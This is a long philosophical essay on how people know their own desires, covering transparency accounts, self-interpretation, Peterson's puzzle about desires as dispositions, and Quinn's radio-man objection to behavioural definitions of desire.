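Ashwell (2012) argues in *Deep, dark…or transparent?* that the exception is also too narrow. Suppose the sofa is comfortable, so there is something good about staying on it. Byrne's exception no longer applies, but the man may still know that he doesn't want to go cycling. Not all such cases involve laziness. Ashwell judges that it is valuable to have children in a loving home, but she finds no desire in herself to have any, and she thinks the childless life she intends to lead is good in many ways.

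She adds that the man on the sofa would have to know what he wants before he could know what he intends. If he sees nothing good about staying, the only reason he can give is that he doesn't want to go. This objection is less convincing, because a listless man may just notice that he is staying put, without having decided to stay for any reason.

Besides these cases of valuing without wanting, there are cases of wanting without valuing, as when Ashwell wants another glass of wine but judges that it would be a bad idea. Byrne can account for the wine by using "valuable" in a weak sense, on which a thing is valuable if there is something to be said for it. But the weaker the sense, the more things people value without wanting them. *Knowing Our Desires*, an earlier conference version of Ashwell's article, gives the example of burning precious family photographs. Burning them would keep her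 warm on a cold night, but she knows that she has no desire to do it.

Ashwell suggests that a defender of transparency should appeal to *appearances* of value instead of judgements. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines look different in length even to someone who knows that they are equal. Similarly, the wine can look attractive to someone who judges that she would be better off without it. A person can also make a judgement without any appearance. A man may believe that there is a tree behind a fence because somebody told him so, and Ashwell believes her dentist that flossing is desirable, though it doesn't appeal to her at all. On this proposal, Jim knows that he wants tea because tea looks good to him.

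This deals with both kinds of case but, as she acknowledges, it requires a faculty for seeing value in things, and probably also a causal connection by which wanting tea makes tea look good. Transparency was supposed to make such additions unnecessary. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, objects further that "Does this look desirable to me?" is already a question about one's own mind.

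In the conference version, *Knowing Our Desires*, Ashwell goes further and doubts that thinking about the object alone could ever be enough. Kent Berridge's experiments on rats and mice suggest that wanting a thing and liking it depend on different processes. If things look good to someone when he likes them, whether or not he wants them, then something could look delightful to him and he could still know that he felt no pull towards it. To notice the pull, or its absence, he has to attend to himself. Ashwell therefore proposes that we think about the object but also "keep one eye on ourselves". Jim would think about the tea and notice how the thought of it moved him.

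She also argues from child development. If desirability looked like a plain property of the cake, as brownness does, young children should assume that everyone wants what they want. But by about two and a half they talk readily about people wanting different things. The evidence is mixed, because the 14-month-olds in Repacholi and Gopnik's experiment seem to have made that assumption when they gave the experimenter whichever food they liked themselves.

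Divided attention plausibly describes what people do when they ask themselves whether they feel like going for a run. It is less clearly an alternative to the other accounts, because we would still have to explain how a person notices the pull, and an inner sense is one possible explanation.

### Later versions of transparency

In *Desire and Self-Knowledge*, Fernández (2007) proposes that we form beliefs about our desires from our grounds for having them. In *Transparent Desires and the Uniformity of Self-Knowledge*, Cortés Bau (2024) explains that these grounds can be an urge, a value, or another desire together with a belief. For example, a woman who wants to get to the airport and believes that the bus goes there will normally come to want to take the bus. Fernández thinks that the same desire and belief also lead her to believe that she wants to take the bus. She "bypasses" the desire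 and goes straight from its grounds to the belief that she has it. Similarly, Jim's urge for tea would give rise to both his desire for tea and his belief that he wants it.

But the grounds are in the person's mind too, so we can ask how she is aware of them. Cortés Bau imagines somebody who feels uneasy at a party. If she has an urge to leave, the urge can't be just the unpleasant feeling, because the same feeling might make her lock herself in the bathroom, or force herself to dance in the hope that it would pass. Fernández answers that she need only experience the urge, without forming any belief about it. Ashwell thinks this requires a direct causal link between an urge and a belief about a desire, which is quite like an internal scanner. If so, Fernández is closer to Armstrong than to Evans.

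In *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, Roche (2023) defends Byrne's approach by requiring that a person judge a thing desirable *all things considered*. Roche loves music and knows a great teacher, so learning the tuba would be desirable in some respects. But he lacks the time and the tuba would be bad for his back, so he judges learning it undesirable on balance and concludes, correctly, that he does not want to. This requirement handles the case of the burning photographs, since keeping warm is only one consideration among several. It may also handle the case of the comfortable sofa, if the man's apathy leads him to judge cycling undesirable on balance.

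Roche also gives a reason to expect that what we judge desirable and what we want will usually match. His interest in personal identity makes him both want to watch the television series *Severance* tonight and think that watching it would be good. The judgement and the desire are different states, but they have a common cause.

His version makes wanting without valuing harder to explain. Sinclair, a smoker, has decided he urgently needs to quit. He keeps checking his watch before his break, and he can't stop picturing a cigarette. Under the rule, he should conclude that he doesn't want one. Roche replies that Sinclair may have only an urge, which Roche distinguishes from a desire. Alternatively, Sinclair may infer that he wants a cigarette from his anxiety and the images in his mind, and let this inference override the rule. But it would be odd if a smoker had to collect evidence to discover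 his craving, while his colleague could tell without any evidence that she would like a biscuit.

Shimamura objects to Byrne, Ashwell and others who look to desirability that judging tea desirable is not the same as wanting it, and so cannot guarantee that one wants it. Evans's procedure works because a person who answers that it is raining is already exercising his ability to believe that it is. We therefore need a question about tea such that anyone who says yes to it is already moved to get some. Shimamura's question is roughly "Will I get some tea?", provided that the person asking would say yes whether or not there was evidence that he will. The proviso excludes mere predictions, such as that of a man who gets up at seven every day and expects to do so tomorrow without particularly wanting to.

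If something stands in Jim's way, he asks himself instead whether he *would* get some tea, other things being equal. Someone who hopes that a friend has survived a hurricane asks himself what he would choose if the outcome were up to him.

This account covers desires that the other versions of transparency miss. Michael Stocker described a man whose whole day has gone badly and who wants to ruin the little he did accomplish because he sees nothing good in doing so. But Shimamura gains this breadth by counting anything that motivates a person as a desire. On this account, a tired student who says at midnight "I will study, though I do not want to" does want to study, in the broad sense of "want" that Heathwood distinguished. Byrne doesn't want, in his own sense of the word, to go to dinner with his tedious companion, and asking himself whether he will go does not help him discover this.

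### Katherine

Sometimes no amount of thought about the object seems to help. Lawlor describes a woman, Katherine, who is watching her son sleep in his crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head. They startle her, and she can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question or something else. She needs to decide whether to have another child, but whether she *wants* one is a separate question. She could list everything desirable about a second child and still not know.

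While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, Katherine notices herself lingering over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance announces her pregnancy, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She says to herself, "I think I want another child", and waits to see whether she resists the idea. This may not settle the question, because she has felt wistful about her son's growing up for months. So she deliberately goes back over what she has imagined. She may notice that the child she pictures is always just like her son, in which case she may really want to have *him* all over again. Or she may find that she likes to linger even over the thought of a newborn's cries and of getting up in the night to feed it.

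Lawlor calls this method "causal self-interpretation". Katherine asks what makes her keep coming back to these thoughts, not whether they are reasonable, and infers that the most likely cause is a desire. Lawlor speculates that a desire might have such effects because a person's attention is limited, and she is more likely to act on a desire if it causes images that catch and hold her attention.

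Two characteristic signs suggest that Katherine has found the right answer. The desire explains why her mind is so full of babies, and once she has said "I want another child", her thoughts change. She begins to feel hope or anticipation, and instead of asking "do I want this?" she asks "how might we?" Neither sign is conclusive. Some people are so uncomfortable not knowing what they want that they cling to the first answer they think of. Katherine may also keep the old baby clothes for a while to try out the desire, so being able to live with an answer does not prove that it is correct.

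Lawlor calls Katherine's knowledge a "cognitive accomplishment" because Katherine worked to infer a desire that existed whether or not she discovered it, and she could have failed. On Shoemaker's account, she would have known of the desire as soon as she had it, so she would have had nothing to find out. Lawlor also rejects Richard Moran's view that people ordinarily know what they want by making up their minds about what *to* want.

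Lawlor's argument assumes that Katherine already wanted another child. The main evidence is Katherine's feeling that there is an answer to be found, but she could be mistaken. Lawlor also cites the change that follows when Katherine says that she does want another child, but we would expect the same change if saying it had helped to create the desire.

The inference Lawlor describes can be so quick that a person hardly notices it, as when someone hears the words "Point Reyes" in her mind and concludes that she would like to see that part of California again. But Lawlor does not claim that people always find out what they want this way. She grants that when you want something cool to drink, you often seem just to know it, so her account suits Katherine much better than it suits Jim.

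### Could Pam use the same method?

These methods differ in whether Pam could use them too (peculiar access) and in how far they protect Jim from mistakes (privileged access).

Jim's inner scanner scans only Jim because of how his brain is wired. Roche reads Armstrong and Lycan as accepting that this restriction is merely psychological. If a surgeon could connect the scanner to Pam's brain, Pam would detect Jim's desire for tea in the same way as he does. How often Jim was wrong about his desires would depend on how well the scanner worked. Conlan and colleagues object that even a scanner in perfect order could sometimes give the wrong result, leaving Jim believing that he wanted tea when he didn't, although he was rational and nothing in him had broken down. They cite Tyler Burge's arguments that such "brute" errors are not generally possible in self-knowledge. These arguments are more convincing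 about belief than about desire, since even Byrne allows that Jim could be wrong about wanting tea in ordinary circumstances.

On Shoemaker's account, no surgeon could help Pam, because Jim knows that he wants tea by being the one who wants it. But this rules out only one kind of mistake. If rational people always know what they want, Jim cannot want tea without knowing it, but he might still believe he wants tea when he doesn't.

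Other people could use Lawlor's method to work out what Katherine wants. If she told her husband about all her daydreams, he could make the same inference and might reach the right answer before she did. But only Katherine has the evidence at first hand. This is fairly close to Ryle's view that a person has the advantage of hearing what he silently says to himself. Having more evidence should make her less likely to be wrong, but she also has more at stake than a friend would, and may be too eager to settle the question.

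Byrne's rule about belief fails when we apply it to other people. The Philadelphia Phillies were originally called the Quakers, but it would be silly to conclude from this that Pam believes they were. His rule about desire can fail in a similar way. If Pam walked the three miles to work tomorrow, she would avoid a terrible traffic jam and get promoted for her foresight. Walking is therefore desirable, but she knows none of this and wants to drive.

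The contrast is less sharp with desire, however. Cortés Bau discusses a rule from the philosopher Casey Doyle, which is to conclude that *Alex* wants to do something if it is a desirable option. People follow rules like this with some success. For example, a host who serves cold drinks on a hot afternoon without asking whether anyone wants one is usually right that the guests do.

Byrne could say that what matters is whether a thing is desirable *for* the person in question. Chess, for example, delights one person and bores another. Cortés Bau objects that Jim would then have to consider his own attitudes and would no longer be looking only at the world. Roche reasonably replies that someone may judge a bridge unsafe partly because he feels afraid crossing it, but his judgement is still about the bridge. Jim's tastes can likewise affect how good tea seems to him without his thinking about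 them. Pam's tastes affect her judgement in the same way, so the rule works better for Jim than for her when the question is what Jim wants. If they had very similar tastes and were equally thirsty, she might do almost as well as he does.

Shimamura's question gives Jim a clearer advantage, at least when he can answer it by deciding. Pam can predict whether Jim will make tea, but she can't decide it for him. He loses much of this advantage when the question is hypothetical. In Shimamura's example, a man's friend Ken has an agonising disease that only a million-dollar operation can cure. The man sincerely tells Ken's wife on the telephone that he would definitely help if there were anything he could do. Just after hanging up, he learns that he has won a million dollars in the lottery, and he finds that he is not willing to spend it on Ken. Shimamura accepts that people make such mistakes about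 their desires, and predicts that they will make more of them when the hypothetical question is harder to answer reliably. The man was in effect predicting how he would behave if he were rich, and Ken's wife may have been able to predict that better than he could.

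## If a desire is a disposition, can it be known from the inside?

The man who promised to help Ken was wrong about what he would do with a million dollars, and most of us would be no better at predicting our own behavior. But if desires are dispositions, what a man wants depends on what he would do and feel in circumstances he may never have been in. It is then hard to see how Jim could know whether he wants tea as soon as someone asks him.

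Peterson develops this worry into a puzzle. It concerns peculiar and privileged access together, which he takes to require very secure knowledge. If we call this combination "special access", the puzzle consists of three claims:

- All desires are dispositional states.
- We have special access to some of our desires.
- We do not have special access to any dispositional state.

These claims cannot all be true. If Jim has special access to his desire for tea, and all desires are dispositional, then he has special access to a dispositional state, which contradicts the last claim. Any two are consistent, so giving up any one would solve the puzzle.

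### Why believe each claim?

Strict dispositionalism is the claim that all desires are dispositional. Most philosophers who define desire by action accept it, and Peterson thinks the best versions of the pleasure theory imply it too. These philosophers identify desires by their effects, and a desire has its effects only when conditions are right. Peterson suspects that some also think a passing event is too brief to be a desire.

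To show that we have special access to some desires, Peterson describes Carson, whose car breaks down in remote Nevada during a heat wave. Carson sets off on foot, runs out of water, becomes almost unbearably thirsty, and judges that he wants water. He is very unlikely to be wrong, and he did not have to observe his own behavior to find out. Most philosophers accept that people can know their own minds by some method that nobody else can use on them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*. But Carson may know only how his throat feels with this much security, and his belief that he wants water may be a short inference from that feeling. Peterson acknowledges that a growing number of philosophers, including Carruthers and Schwitzgebel, think we have special access to much less than people used to suppose, or to nothing at all.

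The argument that we have no special access to dispositions comes from Brie Gertler's *Self-Knowledge* (2011). She argues that knowing one is disposed to do something requires knowing that one would do it under certain conditions. What a person would do or feel in a new situation depends on many factors, and she thinks he cannot learn about all of them by introspection or any other exclusively first-personal method. For example, a man who wonders whether he would go back into a burning house for his dog can recall how he has behaved in other emergencies, but his sister could draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Peterson adds that such an inference would not be secure enough for special access anyway.

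Michael Smith told Peterson that this is the claim he would reject. One good reason to reject it is that Gertler's argument concerns what a person would actually do, but a disposition can be masked. We can know that a glass is fragile without knowing whether someone has packed it in a box, and Carson could know that he is disposed to drink without knowing whether he will faint before he reaches a tap.

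The other reason is that a person might know he has a disposition without thinking of it as one. People knew that there was water in their cups long before anyone knew that water is H2O. Likewise, Carson might know that he wants water, and wanting water might be a disposition, although he has never thought about what he would do under various conditions. Someone who offers the definition as a discovery about what desires are can give this reply, but someone who thinks that "wanting" *means* being disposed to act cannot.

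Neither reason explains how Carson knows. Peterson agrees that Gertler's argument is too brief, but defends her conclusion by arguing that we have no special access to our dispositions under any of the main accounts of self-knowledge.

### Acquaintance

Bertrand Russell held in 1912 that we know some things by "acquaintance", meaning directly, rather than through knowing something else. A woman looking at a table knows about the table through her visual experience of it, but she knows about the experience directly. Peterson takes Russell's test for acquaintance to be whether one can rationally doubt that the thing exists. The woman can doubt that the table exists, since she might be hallucinating, but she can hardly doubt that she is having the experience.

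By this test, Carson is acquainted with his feeling of thirst but not with any disposition to drink, because he can rationally doubt that he would drink if he found a stream. Acquaintance therefore seems limited to occurrent states, which may include some manifestations of dispositions. Modern defenders of acquaintance keep to this limit. *Renewed Acquaintance* (Gertler 2012), for example, defends it as an account of how we know the felt qualities of experience. So acquaintance could explain how Carson knows what he wants only if his wanting water were something he feels.

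### Scanners, rules and rational agents

Armstrong's inner scanner need not provide certainty, so it might seem better suited to detecting dispositions. Peterson objects that the scanner is supposed to work like vision, and we do not see the fragility of a vase. We see the vase shatter and infer that it was fragile. Some philosophers identify a disposition with its underlying structure, so that a sugar cube's solubility, for example, might be its crystalline structure. Peterson replies that we cannot see the crystalline structure either, and that if a scanner could detect complex structures in the brain, neuroscience would be much easier than it is.

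This answer is unconvincing. The tongue detects sugar by responding to the structure of its molecules, but tasting sugar doesn't teach anyone what that structure is. Similarly, a scanner might respond to a structure in Jim's brain and cause him to believe that he wants tea, without teaching him anything about neurons.

Peterson's objection to Nichols and Stich is stronger. They propose a mechanism that copies the content of a state of mind and puts "I believe that" or "I want" in front of it. Alvin Goldman asked what determines which words the mechanism adds, since a person can believe, hope or want the same thing, and Nichols and Stich distinguish these attitudes by their causes and effects. Peterson adds that if the mechanism were as simple as they suggest, people would rarely be unsure whether they believe that the next president will be a liberal or merely hope so.

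Peterson uses the example of Sandy to object to Byrne's rule that we should believe we want what is desirable. Other people have influenced Sandy to judge that a career in medicine is desirable, but he puts off enrolling in the courses he would need, and talk of his future as a doctor puts him in a bad mood. If he followed the rule, he would wrongly conclude that he wants to be a doctor. Peterson thinks such mistakes are common because people often judge what is desirable by whatever reasons come most easily to mind. But he admits that people are probably quite reliable in simple cases, such as judging whether a glass of water is desirable. This is a large concession, because the puzzle requires special access only to some desires, and Carson's desire for water is the main example.

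Peterson gives another example against the exception Byrne added for the man on the sofa. In it, a man knows that staying in to read Borges would be desirable, but he intends to go out with Sam, a loutish business associate. He sees nothing desirable in the evening with Sam, yet he would surely conclude that he wants to stay in and read. Byrne's exception implies that he would not conclude this if he also thinks that going out is no better overall. Byrne could answer that the man does think going out is better overall, since otherwise he would stay at home. This is plausible if the man needs Sam's business, and the case then resembles Byrne's own example of dinner with a tedious companion.

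Richard Moran and Tyler Burge argue, in different ways, that people could not reason critically about their attitudes without knowing them. Peterson replies that their arguments show at most that reasoners know their attitudes, not that they know them as securely as special access requires. Knowing occurrent attitudes might also be enough for critical reasoning. Against Shoemaker, he describes a graduate student who sincerely believes she doesn't want a job at a research university, but frets about whether UCLA received her application. If wanting the job came with a belief that she wants it, she would have contradictory beliefs. He thinks too many people are like her for it to be plausible that they all have such contradictory beliefs.

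### A dilemma for self-interpretation

Lawlor's self-interpretation seems to suit dispositions better than these other methods do, since we ordinarily infer dispositions from their manifestations. Peterson asks which manifestations a person is supposed to use. If desires are dispositions to act, the best evidence of them is actions, which other people can also observe. So Katherine, who wonders whether she wants another child, must start from inner promptings such as a daydream or a twinge of envy.

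Such promptings can easily mislead her. She may infer from her envy that she wants another child, when she really wants the experience of telling people that she is pregnant. More evidence would help, but people have limited time and attention and often settle such questions on very few promptings.

A defender of self-interpretation could point to easier cases. Someone who has a hunger pang and thinks that food sounds good can infer that he wants to eat, and will almost always be right. Peterson replies that we cannot say how reliable this inference is until we know what kind of inference it is. Inferences from inner promptings to desires are not very reliable, but inferences from bodily sensations to the desires that go with them are much more so, and this inference is of both kinds. We could keep narrowing the kind until it included only one person's hunger on one day in June. Philosophers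 call this the generality problem. It is a real difficulty for any theory that explains knowledge by reliability, including theories of what we know by sight, so it gives no special reason to distrust inferences from hunger.

Katherine might instead look for a better prompting than envy. The best would be a feeling of being drawn to having another child, especially if it moved her to raise the subject with her husband. But a conscious event that moves a person to pursue something does what a desire is supposed to do, so Peterson would count it as an occurrent desire. Katherine could then have good evidence of her disposition, but only because some desires are not dispositions, which a strict dispositionalist cannot accept.

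So the strict dispositionalist faces a dilemma, because the promptings are either unreliable signs of desire or occurrent desires themselves. His best reply is that the feeling of being drawn to something manifests a desire but is not itself a desire. If people who feel drawn to water are nearly always disposed to drink, the feeling is a reliable sign of the disposition, whichever of the two we call the desire. The dilemma therefore depends on a further argument that the feeling is a desire.

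Peterson also objects that Katherine has exclusive access only to the promptings, not to the desire, since her husband could make the same inference from her report. But he is more lenient about Armstrong's scanner. He counts scanning as exclusively first-personal because people are not wired to scan each other's brains, and would not be unless the world were very different. By that standard, Katherine's inference looks exclusive too, because she can start from the feeling while her husband has to start from what she tells him. Peterson answers that a long piece of reasoning does not become first-personal just because one of its premises is. That seems right, but it is less persuasive when the reasoning is a single short step from a feeling to a desire.

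### Desire as a felt attraction

Peterson solves the puzzle by giving up strict dispositionalism. He thinks some desires are felt attractions, a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. His main illustration is the heroine of Theodore Dreiser's novel *Sister Carrie*, who walks through a Chicago department store among slippers, laces and purses, feeling "the drag of desire". If Carrie had the money and bought these things, he thinks the best explanation would be that the attraction she felt moved her to buy them. He agrees with the action theorists that a desire is a state that moves people to act, given suitable beliefs, so he concludes that the attraction is a desire.

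But he argues that no disposition has a feel, though its manifestations can, just as fragility is not sharp even though broken glass is. So if some desires are felt, not all desires are dispositions.

Peterson argues that the attraction is not just a mixture of emotions such as delight and nervous anticipation, because an alcoholic can feel drawn to a drink without delight, and a person can feel drawn to something he does not expect to get.

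The step from "the attraction moves Carrie to act" to "the attraction is a desire" is harder to defend. Some functionalists hold that a desire is the state that moves the agent. Others hold that to have a desire is to be in the more general condition of having *some* state that moves the agent. On this second view, the attraction's having a feel would not imply that the desire has one, just as a goalkeeper's being tall does not imply that the position of goalkeeper is tall. Many functionalists prefer this view because it allows a human being and an octopus to have the same kind of desire, even though very different states move them. Peterson is willing to say that human and octopus desires are different kinds of state, which many philosophers would find hard to accept. In a later article, *The Self-Knowledge of Combinatory States*, Peterson (2024) describes claims about the felt quality of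 attitudes as controversial.

If desires can be felt attractions, a person can find out what she wants by a method Peterson calls "phenomenal simulation". A woman in a restaurant who wonders whether she wants the eggplant soufflé imagines ordering it and attends to whether she feels drawn to ordering it. If she does, that attraction is her desire, so she does not have to predict what she will order. Peterson compares this with acquaintance, because she seems to be aware of the attraction directly. He does not claim that the method is infallible, and he allows that an attraction can be too faint to notice. The method resembles Ashwell's suggestion that we think about an object while attending to ourselves, but Peterson adds that we notice the desire itself.

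### Desire as an appearance of goodness

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie also think that desires are conscious states, but of a different kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, they hold that to want something is for it to *appear good* to you. This appearance is more complicated than an appearance of cold or white light, and the entry compares it to something's looking like Mikhail Gorbachev. It also differs from a belief. Stampe points out that a person can consistently say that he believes something is good although it does not seem good to him, but he cannot consistently say that he wants it although it does not seem good.

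This theory could also explain how Carson knows that he wants water, since he is well placed to know how things appear to him. It even fits Peterson's example of an alcoholic who wants a glass of wine while believing that there is nothing good about having one. The wine could still look good to him, as Ashwell's wine did to her.

Rats are a problem for the theory, as the encyclopedia entry notes. They seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat. Peterson's account has the advantage that a felt pull requires less sophistication. Both accounts face an objection from Hulse, Read and Schroeder that nothing in consciousness could be a desire, because consciousness represents how things are, whereas a desire concerns how they should be. Peterson could reply that a felt pull need not represent how things are. This reply is harder for Stampe and Oddie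 to use, because they compare desires to perceptions.

A strict dispositionalist might adapt the theory by defining a desire as a disposition to have things appear good. Peterson doubts that this disposition would be a state of mind. A man facing away from a red wall is disposed to see red if he turns round, but he is not yet in any visual state. Peterson raises the same objection to defining desires as dispositions to feel pleasure.

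### Is the attraction the desire or a sign of it?

Schwitzgebel describes these experiences differently. In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, he places short-term and long-term desires on one spectrum, differing only in how long the dispositions last. A craving for beer is then only a sign or manifestation of the desire. Peterson, following Tim Crane, distinguishes occurrent states from dispositions partly on the ground that occurrent states have a duration we can measure by the clock. But from ten past four until a quarter past, Schwitzgebel could have the dispositions of someone who wants a beer. So the brevity of a desire doesn't show that it isn't a disposition.

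The two philosophers would probably disagree about the man whose sudden longing to play the cello may only seem to be a desire. Peterson could say that the man really did want to play for a moment. But if the longing would not have moved him to play even then, with a cello in his hands, Peterson has to deny that it was a desire, because he thinks a state's role in producing action is what makes it a desire. He even allows that if the states that move us to act didn't feel like anything, it would still be reasonable to call them desires.

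Gertler's problem then returns. If a feeling is a desire because it tends to produce action, the man cannot tell that his longing is a desire just by noticing how it feels. He also has to know what it would lead him to do in suitable conditions, and Gertler denied that we have special access to that. Peterson suggests in a footnote that a more cautious description would be that the person is aware of "that which is a desire". But someone can be aware of something that is a desire without knowing that it is one, just as he can see a spy without knowing that the man is a spy.

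Carson may have learned from experience that feelings like his lead people to drink. A strict dispositionalist can then say that he has learned to treat the feeling as a sign of a disposition. Or Carson may recognise wanting directly, without knowing anything about its effects. The dispositionalist can then ask why Carson could not recognise a disposition in the same way. Either explanation of how Carson knows that his felt attraction is a desire weakens the argument against special access to dispositions.

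The answer to the puzzle also depends on how secure special access has to be. Peterson requires something close to certainty or perfect reliability, whereas Byrne requires only more security than we have about other people's minds. Jim's belief that he is disposed to drink the tea in front of him surely meets Byrne's standard, but phenomenal simulation may not meet Peterson's. The woman in the restaurant may mistake general hunger for a desire for soufflé, or be drawn to the idea of impressing her companion by ordering it.

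### What about standing desires?

Peterson begins his dissertation with examples of desires he knows he has, such as wanting water when he is thirsty, wanting his friends to be healthy, and wanting Chicago's elevated trains to be cleaner and more efficient. He presumably wants cleaner trains even when he isn't thinking about them, so this is a standing desire. He accepts that standing desires exist and are dispositional, and he counts them as desires because they manifest themselves in occurrent desires, which move people to act. But he also argues that nobody has special access to a dispositional state, so his solution does not give him special access to his desire for cleaner trains.

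If he imagines clean trains and feels drawn to them, it doesn't follow that he wanted them all along. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, makes a similar point about belief. She imagines a person who finds out whether her toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. If the person succeeds, she can truly say that they are wiggling, but she has not learned whether they were wiggling when someone asked. In the same way, a person who looks out of the window to decide whether she believes it is raining may only then form the belief. Peterson says that phenomenal simulation sometimes creates a desire, as reading a menu may do. So when the woman in the restaurant feels drawn to the soufflé, she learns that she wants it now, but not whether she wanted it when she came in.

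Gertler considers how a person could avoid this problem with a belief she already holds but has never thought about, such as that there are no bicycles on the moon. She must decide whether there are any using only the evidence she already has, since new evidence might give her a new belief. Ben, who has wanted new skates for two months, could similarly imagine owning them without first learning anything new about skates. But this precaution works less well for desire, because imagining something can make a person start to want it. Ben could also remember feeling drawn to skates on other days. He would then be inferring a standing desire from its manifestations, much as Katherine does. Peterson has argued that this method is neither exclusive nor secure enough for special access.

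Peterson's objection to dispositional versions of the other theories also causes trouble for his own account, on which a standing desire seems to be only a disposition to feel attraction. If a disposition to feel pleasure is not a state of mind, it is unclear why a disposition to feel attraction should be one. Peterson admits this part of his view needs more work. He is also not convinced that standing desires produce action, because he thinks felt attraction is what moves us. But a man may get up at four and fill the kettle while arguing on the telephone, without noticing any attraction to tea. Peterson could say the attraction was too faint for the man to notice. But then the man could not have learned from it that he wanted tea, though he would probably say so at once if a colleague asked.

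## Does a definition by effects leave out the agent's point of view?

Suppose the man at the desk could use a machine to learn, instantly and without error, everything he was disposed to do, feel and think. Peterson's puzzle about how anyone could know a disposition from the inside would no longer be a problem for him. If his colleague asked whether he wanted tea, he would check the machine and correctly answer that he did. But he would be talking about himself as a doctor talks about a patient, which doesn't seem to be how people ordinarily relate to what they want.

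A philosopher could accept that dispositions are easy to know and still object that a list of effects describes wanting only as it looks to someone else.

### The man who turns on radios

In *Morality and Action* (1993), Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that made him try to turn on any radio he saw was off. He would not do it to hear music, news or anything else, or as a means to some other end. Quinn thought this state might help explain causally why he turned on a particular radio, "but it does not make the act sensible".

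As Smithies and Weiss describe the radio man, his behaviour depends on his beliefs, so it is not a reflex. He will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes someone has wired them to explosives. He therefore satisfies the behavioural analysis, since he is disposed to do whatever he believes will get radios turned on. But if he asks himself why he is doing this, he can find nothing in its favour. He doesn't feel like listening and doesn't enjoy working the switch. Smithies and Weiss add that he would have to watch his own behaviour to discover that he had the disposition.

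If someone asks Jim why he is filling the kettle, he can say that a cup of tea would be hot and refreshing. The radio man can only say that he seems to be the sort of person who turns on radios. Anscombe made a related point in *Intention* about someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. We would ask him what he wanted it for, and if he said he just wanted it, we would still want to know what was desirable about it.

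Quinn concluded that a disposition cannot make an action reasonable unless the person also thinks the action leads to something good. Smithies and Weiss agree that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, but they think Quinn requires too much. A hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it can't form beliefs about what is good. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy gives him a good reason to help a runaway slave, although he believes he morally ought to turn the man in. They think the radio man lacks any tendency to feel *attracted* to turning on radios. Feeling attracted is different from feeling compelled, since a person may have an irresistible urge to vomit without finding vomiting appealing.

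In *Four Objections to the Standard Story of Action (and Four Replies)* (2012), Michael Smith defends the view that the radio man has a desire. He points out that the urge will have no effect if the man has a stronger disposition against it, for example because you have threatened to shoot him if he touches a radio. The urge's effect also depends on where he believes the radios are. Ordinary desires work the same way. A blog post that quotes this reply, *Detailing the Dispositional Theory of Desire* (2018), objects that Smith has conceded Quinn's point. If the man would leave a radio alone for $1,000 but not for $10, the post argues, he must place some value on turning it on. This doesn't follow, because a disposition can be strong without the person seeing any value in what it leads to. A man might keep biting his nails despite a $10 fine, and stop for a $1,000 fine, without seeing anything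 good about bitten nails.

The post also gives a more ordinary case. For twelve years its author turned right on leaving work, towards the bus station. After the city replaced that station with a new one to the left, the author still turned right quite a few times. This was a disposition to act without a desire, but it is less of a problem for the behavioural analysis than the radio man is. The author knew that the station was now on the left, so turning right did not depend on any belief about how to get something. The radio man does act on such beliefs, and might well check the plug if a radio stayed silent.

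Smith also accepts that the radio man lacks something. According to Smithies and Weiss, he says most people like the world to be the way they are disposed to make it, and the radio man does not. Smithies and Weiss prefer to say that the radio man isn't disposed to feel attracted to the prospect, because people can be attracted to a retirement that will bore them, or enjoy a party they were dreading. On either account, he lacks a further disposition. A mixed analysis can include it, so the radio man is a good objection only to definitions in terms of action alone.

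But it matters which feelings we add. Suppose he felt a warm glow whenever he thought about radios being on. If the glow were just another thing that happened to him, he would still see no point in what he was doing. It would help only if it made turning on radios seem worth doing. Smithies and Weiss can explain this, because they think that presenting something in a positive light is part of what it is like to feel attracted to it. So a mixed analysis can answer Quinn, as long as some of the reactions on its list are ways things strike the person and not just sensations.

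### Knowing what one is doing

The radio man at least knows that he is turning on a radio while he does it. In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus describes a man who is walking to the zoo when a friend phones and asks what he is doing. The man can answer without looking around to see where he seems to be heading, or remembering that he thought of a penguin at breakfast. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation, and she argued that a person must know what he is doing in this way if he is doing it intentionally.

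In Anscombe's example, a man is pumping water into a cistern and the pump handle clicks out a rhythm. If he has noticed the rhythm only by hearing it, it makes no sense to ask what his reason is for tapping it out. It does make sense to ask why he is pumping water, because that is what he is trying to do. He still has to use his eyes to work the pump, and if the pipe has a hole, he may be wrong to think he is filling the cistern.

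Marcus explains how someone could have this knowledge without evidence. The man has concluded that going to the zoo is the thing to do, and because he knows that he is going there, he puts on his shoes and checks that he has money for the tickets. If he had no idea that he was going to the zoo, he could not do these things in order to get there. His knowledge therefore helps bring about what he knows. By contrast, a passer-by who sees him turn in at the gates knows where he is going only because he is already on his way.

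This explanation doesn't apply directly to wanting, because Jim can want tea for an hour without doing anything about it or even deciding to have any.

### Making up one's mind what to want

Richard Moran tries to extend this idea from action to belief and desire. Evans had noticed that people say what they believe by considering the facts. Moran thinks this works because they are making up their minds, and the conclusion they reach *is* their belief. He says the same about many desires. A man who wonders whether he wants to change jobs considers what would be good about the new one. Suppose he wants it because he expects less heavy lifting. If he learns that it involves even more than his present job, we would expect him to stop wanting it, and he does not have to examine himself to see whether the desire has gone.

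Sometimes this connection fails. Moran describes a woman in therapy whose analyst gives her good evidence that she feels betrayed by another child. She accepts the evidence, but when she considers whether that child did betray her, she concludes that the child didn't, or she can't decide. She can report the attitude, as her analyst can, but she can't express it as her own view of what happened. A desire could be like this too. A therapist might convince Owen that he wants his father's approval, although Owen, on reflection, sees nothing worth having in it. He could then treat this desire, like a bad back, as a condition to plan around.

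To show that the woman needs something other than better information, Moran imagines a person with perfect information about her own attitudes. This person takes account of her dreams and passing feelings as well as her behaviour, and she knows her attitudes immediately, without inference or error. Nobody else can know them in this way, so her access to them is both peculiar and privileged. But Moran thinks that if she could not also speak for her attitudes, she would be like someone reading her own mind by telepathy, and would still lack ordinary self-knowledge.

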